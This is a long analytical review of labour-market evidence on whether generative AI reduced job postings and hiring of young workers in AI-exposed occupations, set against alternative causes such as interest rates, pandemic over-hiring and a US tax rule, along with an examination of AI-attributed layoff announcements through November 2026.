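| Main comparison | Across the whole economy | Within the same industry | Over time, within an industry or firm |
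| Period | 2018–2025, relative to the third quarter of 2022 | Changes since ChatGPT, up to early 2026 | September 2023 to November 2025 |
| Result | A gap that opened before ChatGPT and levelled off after 2023 | Down 5%, then 8%, per 10 points of exposure | No effect |

The New York and Dallas teams both found that postings fell in exposed occupations relative to others, but they disagree about whether AI can be the cause. That depends on when the fall began. The New York team found that it began before ChatGPT's release. The Dallas team, Dodini and Smith, give estimates only for the period after the release and don't discuss whether the gap was already opening. A fall of 5% by the end of 2023 would look the same whether or not it was, as in the invented example of cases A and B.

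The best argument for the Dallas result is that it compares jobs within industries. Programmers cluster in technology companies, so a slump in that industry would reduce postings for AI-exposed jobs even without AI. Dallas's model removes the effect of such slumps from the gap, but New York's does not. Removing it might also eliminate the early part of the gap, leaving a clean break at the end of 2022.

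But comparing within industries can't remove a shock that affects one occupation in every industry. If banks, retailers and hospitals all hired too many programmers in 2021 and stopped in 2022, programmers would fall behind in all of them. The obvious test is to add the industry comparison to the New York model and publish the estimates for 2018 to 2022. The Dallas figures would be weak evidence about AI if the pre-trend remained, while the New York team's main objection would be much weaker if it disappeared.

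The other choices probably matter less. A cut-off of 0.2 groups an occupation scoring 0.21 with one scoring 0.7, which could hide losses among the most exposed, but the New York economists got similar results with other cut-offs. A sliding scale uses all the information, but a few occupations with extreme scores can strongly affect the estimate, and many of those are in software, which had its own boom and bust. The scores may also be different versions, since an average of 4 points seems low beside a New York cut-off of 20.

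New York's weights give large occupations the most influence. Dodini and Smith don't mention weights, and if they counted every occupation in an industry equally, small ones would matter as much as large ones. The base period matters least. Choosing a different quarter moves the whole line up or down without changing its shape, so it can't create or remove a pre-trend, but it does change the headline figure. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, so a fall measured from then would look larger than one measured from that autumn.

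Liu and Webber's result is easier to reconcile with the others, because they measured a firm's total postings. A firm that stops advertising for ten clerks and starts advertising for ten electricians would show no change in their data. They also started late, and on Dodini and Smith's estimates, more than half of the fall up to early 2025 had happened by the end of 2023. A firm that asks for machine-learning skills may also be growing because it sells AI, which would hide losses elsewhere.

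Switching between kinds of jobs can't be the whole explanation, since Dodini and Smith found that exposed firms cut their total postings. But exposed firms haven't necessarily adopted AI. An insurer with many claims clerks is highly exposed whether or not it has adopted any.

### Fewer exposed jobs, or different ones

All of these exposure studies give each occupation one fixed score, so they can't measure how employers rewrite a job. Wang and colleagues used language models to list the tasks in each of their 9.4 million postings and rate each task E0, E1 or E2, which gave every posting its own β. The average β rose to 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered.

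They sorted postings into groups by occupation, industry and seniority, and split the change in average exposure since 2021 into three parts. With w for a group's share of postings and E for its average exposure, the formula is

change = Σ(Δw × E₂₀₂₁) + Σ(w₂₀₂₁ × ΔE) + Σ(Δw × ΔE)

The first sum measures the effect of posting a different mix of jobs, and the second measures the effect of different tasks within similar jobs. The third appears when both change together.

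Suppose half of all postings are for copywriters, with exposure of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, copywriters make up 40% of postings and their exposure has fallen to 0.7, while nurses' exposure is unchanged, so the average is 0.4. The change in mix accounts for −0.06, the rewritten copywriting jobs for −0.05, and the overlap between the two for +0.01, for a total of −0.10.

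In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the movement in average exposure, rewritten jobs for 39.5%, and the overlap for the rest. These shares ignore whether each part went up or down. Average exposure fell only slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards.

Rewriting contributed almost nothing until the third quarter of 2023, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies, and its contribution then grew. Interest rates don't obviously explain why employers would remove automatable tasks from advertisements, and the pattern was much the same when Wang and colleagues made comparisons only within sectors. But senior postings began moving away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. Some of the apparent rewriting may also reflect employers describing the same work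 in different words, or a change in which employers are advertising within each group.

A Chinese study, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on the rewriting of job postings. It covers 752.6 million advertisements from five recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. The researchers built a fixed list of 44,479 tasks and scored each one for exposure, meaning how much of it a language model could do. Occupations full of exposed tasks lost a lot of their share of postings. Exposed kinds of task also became less common, but their decline was only about three fifths as steep. Within the occupations that employers kept advertising, the mix of tasks hardly changed.

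The results may differ because Chen and colleagues grouped different phrases for the same task, so rewording alone couldn't change their scores, or because the Chinese and American job markets differ. Coverage of the Chinese sites grew from 30 million advertisements in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, so the team compared shares within each site instead of raw counts. They regard the results as consistent with an ordinary business cycle as well as with AI. The shift away from exposed occupations looks well established in both countries, but the rewriting of jobs looks much less certain.

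### Interest rates, over-hiring and a tax rule

Interest rates are the leading alternative to AI as an explanation for what started the slowdown in white-collar hiring. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of increases in four decades in March 2022, just as postings for AI-exposed jobs peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the most exposed jobs are also the most sensitive to rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, against under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They add that few companies could have replaced staff with AI so quickly. OpenAI didn't open ChatGPT's underlying model to software developers until March 2023, and in late 2023 fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services.

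Google sells AI and might prefer this conclusion, but the timing is easy to check, and the New York Fed also found an early start. The argument is weaker where it relies on exposed postings also having fallen more than others in early 2020. That drop shows that they react strongly to shocks in general, but the 2020 shock was a pandemic, not a rise in rates.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested the explanation with unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect of exposure after the release was large and highly significant when they didn't allow for interest rates, but it disappeared when they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate.

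This is good evidence that a study that dates AI's effect from November 2022 can mistake the effect of interest rates for that of AI, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Interest rates rose once, in the same period that chatbots spread, leaving only a few months in 2022 for a regression to separate their effects. Unemployment insurance claims also miss graduates who never found a first job. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk of unemployment for computing workers rose after ChatGPT.

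The effects of interest rates and ChatGPT are easier to separate in Sweden, where the central bank started raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used 4.6 million Swedish advertisements and found that postings began to fall that month in occupations at every level of AI exposure. Postings in the most exposed occupations fell by about a further 12% relative to the rest, but any extra fall after ChatGPT was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no link between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates, so rates explain the general decline better than they explain why exposed occupations did worse.

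The US data present a similar difficulty. The New York Fed's gap began to open before 2022, so the interest rate rises that began in March 2022 can't have started it. In-person jobs, most of which have low exposure to AI, may have recovered from the pandemic in 2021 faster than office jobs grew. In that case, the gap would have opened because demand for workers such as waiters was rising, even though demand for programmers hadn't yet weakened.

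Pandemic over-hiring is another possible cause. Technology companies took on many staff during the boom and may then have needed fewer. CIO Dive reported in 2025 that an economist at Indeed partly blamed this overstaffing for weak technology hiring. It would explain why software postings fell most, but the evidence is mainly expert judgement, with no estimate of how much of the fall it caused. The length of the slump also suggests that over-hiring is not the full explanation, because companies that hired too many people in 2021 should have worked off most of the surplus by mid-2026. Software postings on Indeed were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level then, while postings overall were about the same as in February 2020.

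The third candidate is a US tax rule. Until 2022, companies could deduct the cost of research, including programmers' pay, in the year they spent it. From 2022 they had to spread it, deducting 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, gives the example of a firm with $1 million in revenue that pays its engineers $1 million. Its taxable profit would have been zero in 2021 and $900,000 in 2022, although it broke even in both years. At the 21% federal rate, it would owe about $189,000 for 2022.

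The extra tax shrinks over time because each year the firm can also deduct part of its costs from earlier years. If its revenue and payroll stayed the same, its taxable profit would be $700,000 in the second year and $500,000 in the third. The tax rule would thus hit hardest in 2022 and 2023, which roughly matches the fall and levelling off in postings. Quartz reported that the rule had helped cause the wave of technology layoffs. Congress then restored the immediate deduction for tax years starting after 2024 (Britton, 2025, *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?*).

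The tax rule is plausibly an extra burden on small software firms, but it can't account for much of the wider pattern. Unemployment risk also rose among office and administrative staff, whose pay mostly falls outside the rule, and a US tax is unlikely to explain the change in Swedish postings.

Interest rates probably explain most of the general fall in postings, and over-hiring probably explains much of the especially deep fall in software. AI may still have added to the decline from late 2023, as the New York economists also concluded. These data aren't enough to reliably separate the causes.

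### How early postings could warn

Postings seem to move well before employment. Postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, and payroll records show employment of young workers in those occupations falling from around November, seven or eight months later. Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation is that employers stop advertising, and their workforce then shrinks as people leave and nobody replaces them. The evidence for this lead comes from a single episode that AI probably didn't start, but the mechanism should work the same way whatever makes employers stop hiring.

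Total postings hide AI's effects much as the national unemployment rate does. Dodini and Smith estimate a loss of 2.6%, smaller than the 7% fall in all US postings on Indeed between February 2025 and mid-2026, so an analyst would have to track individual occupations, preferably within industries.

Even then, the direction of change can mislead. In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that US software postings had risen by almost 15% since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Postings for the most exposed occupations had fallen furthest between May 2022 and May 2026, but had generally recovered the most in the last year of that period. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%.

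AI may have contributed to this recovery by making programmers more productive and therefore more worth hiring. The return of the tax deduction and software's very low starting point may also have helped. The recovery seems at odds with the firms in Dodini and Smith's study, whose postings were still 8–9% lower in early 2026, although Indeed's comparison doesn't control for industry. Whatever the explanation, a warning indicator triggered by exposed postings falling behind would have turned on before ChatGPT existed and turned off while coding agents were spreading.

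Postings are an even worse guide to a jump in AI capabilities, because they change only after employers notice the new ability and revise their hiring plans. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans to match.

The most convincing sign of an automation wave in these data would be a gap in postings between more and less exposed occupations that opened while interest rates were steady, appeared within industries and in several countries, and kept widening as firms used more AI. Researchers have started to link postings to records of firms' AI use, which should help test the last condition. A prolonged fall across many exposed occupations would then be a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a wave, perhaps half a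 year before employment figures confirmed it. Postings can't show whether the missing jobs would have gone to younger or older workers, because an advertisement doesn't record the age of the person hired.

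## Payroll records of young workers

Payroll records give a worker's age, employer, job title and pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to follow millions of US workers from before ChatGPT's release to June 2026. By then, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Most later studies of AI and young workers respond to this one, and several reach different conclusions about the cause.

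### How the study works

ADP, a payroll company whose records help to predict official job counts, serves firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only full-time workers under 70 at firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Using a fixed set of firms prevents ADP's gains and losses of customers from being counted as hiring and firing. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years, but the results were similar when the team let firms enter and leave the sample.

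ADP's job titles link each worker to an occupation. About 30% of the titles were missing, and the team filled in what it could from the same person's earlier or later records. It then divided occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score. The fifths have very different numbers of workers. In a similar sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses for a public dashboard, each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the least exposed fifth had 6.4% of the jobs in November 2022 and the most exposed had 38.3%.

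Within each fifth, the team tracked six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and measured employment against its level in November 2022. Across all ages, employment had grown about 6% in the whole sample by June 2026 and about 4% in the most exposed fifth. The difference was concentrated among the youngest workers. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three.

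### From 13% to 19%

The 19% comes from dividing one of these changes by the other:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as their employment in less exposed jobs. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so 19% is not the share of jobs lost. The two most exposed fifths held about 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022, and an 11% fall in those jobs reduced young employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other jobs offset most of this, leaving a net fall of 1.9%. Young workers held 7.4% of all jobs in the dashboard's sample, so the net fall equals about 0.14% of total employment.

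The paper's headline figure has risen with each version, from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in the next version and 19% in August 2026. The 19% isn't comparable with the earlier figures because they came from a regression that controls for shocks to each firm, while the 19% is the simple comparison above. By that simple measure, the shortfall grew by four points, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in the June 2026 data.

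### Controlling for shocks to each firm

Young people in exposed jobs might work mainly at firms that were in trouble for other reasons. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers inside the same firm, with the regression

log(expected headcount) = a(firm, exposure fifth) + b(firm, month) + γ(exposure fifth, month)

The first term allows for a firm that always has more programmers than cleaners. The second captures anything that affects all of the firm's young staff equally in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. γ is then the extra change in one exposure group relative to the least exposed group.

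Suppose a bank had 100 young workers in its least exposed jobs and 100 in its most exposed jobs in November 2022, and now has 90 in the first group and 80 in the second. The firm-and-month term accounts for the 10% fall common to both groups. The estimate of γ is log(80/90) = −0.118, which means the number of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 11% relative to the least exposed jobs.

The table converts the main estimates to percentages. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no true gap.

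| Change in young employment relative to the least exposed fifth, within firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11% (p = 0.02) | −10% (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, same rules for including firms | −5% (p = 0.26) | −12% (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 version, looser rules | −7% (p = 0.03) | −11% (p = 0.003) |

The August 2025 estimate is slightly below that version's 13% headline. In the new version, under the same rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant. Between the two versions, the team added eleven months of data, improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores, and filled in missing occupations. The team reports that these firm-controlled estimates are the most sensitive to the changes in data handling. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth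 held up.

The simple gap grew over the year, while the closest equivalent of the original headline shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simple comparison because it needs no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the simple comparison lacks the controls for firm-level shocks that made the first version persuasive. However, those controls may also remove part of a real AI effect. If a software company uses AI to manage with fewer juniors of every kind, the firm-and-month term absorbs that loss, and the estimate excludes it.

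### The checks that held, and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations directly and added controls for other possible causes. These estimates use firms present since 2018 and cover workers aged 22–25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Control | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
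| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote advertisements together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controls for interest rates and remote work barely change the gap, and excluding technology doesn't remove it. In the sample of firms present since 2021, the gap was 19.3 points for all occupations, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. These results make over-hiring in technology and the US tax rule on research costs less likely as main causes. The interest-rate check is limited because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

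Education is the exception, since controlling for it halves the gap. But exposure and education nearly coincide, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If the degree share mainly marks work that AI can do, controlling for it removes the effect under study, and the estimate near 18 points is better. If graduates had separate troubles after 2020, such as disrupted schooling, the estimate near 9 is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range. They also found that exposed young workers fell behind in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, which suggests that trouble among graduates can't fully explain the gap.

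The way people use AI gives more specific evidence. The team entered three measures from Anthropic's usage logs into one regression: the share of an occupation's AI use that hands tasks over entirely, the share that involves working alongside the model, and total use. A one-standard-deviation increase in the first measure was associated with about 10% lower employment at ages 22–25, and the association weakened with age. The other two measures had no significant effect on the youngest workers. Interest rates don't obviously explain that pattern. Yin and Ogut found that switching usage logs can reverse an estimate, which is a reason for caution, although this result held both with consumer logs from early 2025 and with later logs that included use through other companies' software.

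### The gap was already moving

Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work suffered less in the pandemic. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and by mid-2026 they were about 17 points below their 2018–19 relative position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, and that the decline continued for years after interest rates peaked.

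Both points have some force, but the speed of the decline counts against the AI explanation. The decline was 13 points over roughly 29 months before ChatGPT, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points over the 43 months afterwards, or about 0.4 points a month. On these rounded figures, it didn't speed up when ChatGPT arrived or when far more capable models followed.

The gap's long duration also proves less than it seems to. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller than among those in the least exposed ones, while a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022. A cut in hiring takes years to show fully in headcount. A firm that hires 100 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all until they turn 26 has 400 young staff. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year, it will have 380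 young staff after one year, 360 after two and 320 after four, when the fall stops. One lasting cut in late 2022, whatever its cause, would therefore produce a gap that widened until late 2026.

Real young workers change jobs often, so a single cut in hiring would reach its full effect sooner than in this example. A gap still widening in June 2026 is therefore some evidence that hiring weakened again after the first drop.

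### ADP's sample and the national surveys

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed jobs, and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants. Between 2022 and 2024, young employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which samples households nationwide, the gap was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

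The gap was similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP. The sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs did far better than in unexposed jobs in the survey but slightly worse in ADP. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the Census Bureau changing its population weights for 2024. In unweighted counts of respondents, the overall gap is 4.7 points. Young people's employment in exposed office jobs probably did fall behind in professional, information and financial services, but the 19% figure is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

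Atkinson and Yamco, in the Dallas Fed article *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, estimated the national effect from the government's monthly household survey. They split occupations into thirds by exposure and took 12-month averages to reduce noise. The employment share of workers aged 20–24 in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. That age group makes up about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone who lost a job had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 points (0.9 points × 0.09). They found that layoffs did not rise and that the drop came from fewer people, such as students, moving straight into work from outside the labour force.

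Studies of total employment find even less. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found no aggregate effect of AI on the labour market, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the same monthly survey that Atkinson and Yamco used. These results agree with the ADP study's first finding, that there has been no widespread displacement. They are weak evidence for or against the claim about 22–25-year-olds, who are too few to change total employment much.

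### Three tests of the cause

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records that link nearly every worker to an employer. The records have no occupation codes, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure and compared young workers across them. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22–24 fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. This is the best confirmation that the pattern extends beyond ADP's customers. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest-rate shocks.

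The timing is harder to explain by AI. Hires dropped immediately after the release, when few firms could have replaced new graduates with a chatbot. Some of Tucker's estimates also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by headcount, had largely recovered by early 2025 because headcount had shrunk. A firm with 80 young staff that hires 32 a year has the same 40% rate as a firm with 100 that hires 40, so an analyst watching only the rate would have concluded that the problem was over.

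A direct test is whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official pay and employment records. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff and office clerks. They found the same decline in young workers' jobs, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots than at others. Their margin of error allows an extra fall of at most a third of a percentage point in the share of young staff at those workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of a total fall of about 0.6.

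The Danish result is the strongest evidence against the AI explanation, but only for the period it covers, which ends in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Comparing adopters with other firms also misses any hiring that AI reduces at firms that haven't adopted it. Managers there might hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, or because they have lost business to adopters. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the opposite in the United States, where junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to others. They identified adopters by job advertisements for people to integrate generative AI, which probably selects a smaller and more committed group than the Danish workplaces that encouraged AI use.

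Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't run the Danish test because ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous. They grouped states by Claude use instead, and the relative employment of the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states that used it most. But those states may also have more technology companies, so this comparison adds little evidence.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose a different cause, remote work, which makes it harder to supervise and train beginners. They collected 243 million hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate regressions, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were in the same regression, the remote-work effect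 remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021–22 later hired fewer juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP's records and got the opposite result from Lambert and Schindler. The AI effect grew when they added remote work, and remote work was not associated with fewer junior hires. The samples differ, and Lambert and Schindler defined juniors by the job and the person's work history, while the ADP team used age. A bigger problem is that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Few jobs have much of one and little of the other, so modest differences between datasets can change which one appears to be the cause. In the ADP data, exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists,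 also lost young workers relative to less exposed ones, which is evidence against remote work as the only cause.

Lambert and Schindler's data also show the junior share of hires falling from early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as the newsletter Forked Lightning points out. Overall, the evidence supports a real decline in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI, which began for reasons other than AI. AI has probably added to the decline since about 2024, though the size of its contribution is unknown and could be zero. Lodefalk and colleagues reached a similar view from Swedish population registers, concluding that generative AI hasn't reduced total employment there but has changed who gets hired.

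### What the monthly dashboard can warn of

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP began publishing the simple comparison as a monthly "Canaries Dashboard". It covers about 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations, and users can choose an age band or look at single occupations such as software developers and home health aides. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, presents it in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* as an early indicator that has already shown AI's effects on software development and customer service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab more cautiously describes the results as correlations. It notes that with the fullest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, so earlier declines probably had other causes.

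The dashboard is fast and detailed, so if an automation wave began with junior office jobs at large, established firms, it would probably show the change before any official source. It would be late to show a wave that began among start-ups, because a firm needs five years of ADP records to be in the sample. It would also be late if the wave began among contractors, who don't appear on the client's payroll. Like job postings, it can't show a jump in AI capabilities until employers act on it.

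A comparison between exposure groups can also understate a decline that affects every group at once, as the October 2026 update illustrates. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of women aged 22–25 had shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth of jobs and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 points. Over the latest year, it shrank by 5.4% and 3.6%, a difference of 1.8 points. Exposed jobs were doing worse than before, but the gap was widening more slowly because the other jobs had also started to shrink. For men, the difference narrowed from 5.2 points to 4.2. This may be noise, since the least exposed fifth is small, but a general slump among young workers or automation spreading into jobs with low exposure scores would produce the same pattern. The dashboard is therefore more informative when each group's growth rate is read alongside the gap.

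A wider gap is weak evidence for AI by itself, because remote work, education and an old cut in hiring all predict one too. Some other readings would be more informative:

- If the gap closed as interest rates fell, while firms' use of AI kept growing, that would count heavily against AI as the main cause.
- If the gap stopped widening in 2027, that would fit a single lasting cut in hiring around 2022. It would count against the idea that better models are steadily replacing more beginners.
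- If young employment fell as fast in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI as in those where they hand tasks over, the best evidence on mechanism would be gone.
- If the gap opened quickly among workers over 35, in several industries and within firms, that would be the clearest warning of an automation wave. Remote work and disrupted schooling give little reason to expect it.

A fall in employment among 26–30-year-olds would be a much weaker signal. People who were 22 when ChatGPT came out turned 26 in 2026, so those who did not get a first job in an exposed occupation will now be missing from the 26–30 age band, even if employers change nothing.

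The dashboard would give earlier warning if it reported monthly hires alongside headcount, because hiring changes first. But payroll records still wouldn't show whether a company left a post empty because of AI or to save money.

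## Hiring freezes and layoffs blamed on AI

Employers sometimes explain why they are cutting jobs or not hiring, in a memo, a press release or a form filed with a state government. These statements often come before anyone has left, and some name AI, so they could be an early warning of an automation wave. They are also easy to distort, because the employer chooses what to say. In 2026, US employers publicly blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced. Yet no employer had cited automation on the layoff form of the one state that asks about it, more than a year after the state added the question.

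### Why a freeze leaves so little trace

A company that stops hiring shrinks because people keep leaving. About 2.1% of US employees quit their jobs in October 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). A firm that lost staff at that monthly rate and replaced nobody would shrink by about 22% in a year without dismissing anyone. Quitting is more common in restaurants and shops than in offices, so an insurer would shrink more slowly.

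A firm that shrinks through a hiring freeze doesn't have to file a layoff notice, and the lost jobs don't appear in layoff counts. Most of the people who leave have another job or are retiring, so they don't claim unemployment benefits. The freeze affects the people the firm would have hired. No one keeps a list of them, and unemployment figures miss those who stay in their old jobs or, like some graduates, return to school.

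A hiring freeze should show up in the official count of hires, but a modest one can go unnoticed there too. Hires fell by 104,000 to 5.365 million in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting*, 2026), but the published hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. A freeze that removed 104,000 hires every month would eliminate more than 1.2 million a year, yet its first month might not change the rounded rate.

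Hiring can stall without unemployment rising. In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A change of 6,000 is well within the survey's margin of error, so it's weak evidence of a slump.

### Three announcements and what followed

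Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company blaming a hiring freeze on AI. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg it had stopped hiring about a year earlier because AI could already do so much of the work. Over that year its headcount fell by 22% to about 3,500, mostly because people left and Klarna didn't replace them. Siemiatkowski put normal turnover at about 20% a year, so the freeze by itself explains nearly all of the fall.

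In May 2025 Klarna partly reversed course. Siemiatkowski said that the company had put too much weight on cost, that the quality of customer service had suffered, and that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. Headcount kept falling, although many headlines described the change as the end of the experiment. By autumn 2025 Klarna had about 2,900 employees, a little over half of the roughly 5,500 it had at the end of 2022.

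Klarna's headcount could keep falling despite the reversal because outside contractors did much of its customer service, and the company wanted the new recruits to work flexibly, somewhat like Uber drivers. Such workers may never appear in a headcount. The headcount alone would therefore not have shown the reversal, which someone reading only the headlines would have mistaken for renewed growth.

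Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, was shrinking its staff before it cited AI as a reason. In April 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a memo that a team asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. But headcount had already fallen from about 11,600 at the end of 2022 to 8,300 at the end of 2023, a year in which Shopify laid off about a fifth of its staff and sold its logistics business. It was 8,100 at the end of 2024, though revenue grew by about a quarter that year. The memo turned an existing practice into a rule and used AI to justify it. An event study that dated Shopify's freeze from the memo would start at least a year too late.

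The main case from late 2026 is the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which announced in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 and gave AI as one of several reasons. Puri (2026), in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*, put the plan at 7,000 jobs. Over four years, that means losing 5% to 9% of the workforce each year. If that many people leave anyway, the company could meet its target with a partial hiring freeze and hardly any layoffs. The outcome isn't known yet, but the plan has a deadline and a target range, which is more than Klarna or Shopify offered.

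All three announcements came with a real or planned fall in headcount, but they can't establish how much of the fall AI caused. Klarna and Shopify had grown quickly during the pandemic and were under pressure to cut costs, like much of the technology industry.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced, using company statements, news reports and state layoff notices. It records a cut in the month of the announcement, even if the jobs won't end until years later. It publishes the totals within days of the month's end.

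Challenger also sorts the cuts by the reason employers give, and has had an AI category since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that these reasons are not verified causes and that announced cuts don't always become job losses.

The shares for each reason add up within a single total, which suggests that Challenger files each cut under one reason. This can miscount cuts at companies like Procter & Gamble, which gave several reasons. If AI accounts for a third of a 7,000-job plan and Challenger files the whole plan under AI, the AI count is too high by about 4,700 jobs. If Challenger files the plan under restructuring, the AI count is too low by about 2,300.

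### November 2026

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from 43,994 in October, according to the firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, compared with 1,265 in October. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of the total and 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025.

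November's figure is more than 16 times October's, but October's was unusually low, and the increase is much smaller when measured from any other base. The March figure in the table is from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

| Base | AI-attributed cuts | November as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 16.6 |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 1.4 |
| Monthly average, January to October 2026 | 12,140 | 1.7 |

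May's figure was higher than November's. The series has jumped and dropped back all year, and November's figure fits that pattern about as well as it fits a new trend.

The jumps are large because a few big announcements dominate the count. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, compared with 2,304 a year earlier. Insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record, compared with 649. Together, the two industries announced 19,565 more cuts than in November 2025, but the total for all industries rose by only 4,000, so the other industries announced about 15,600 fewer.

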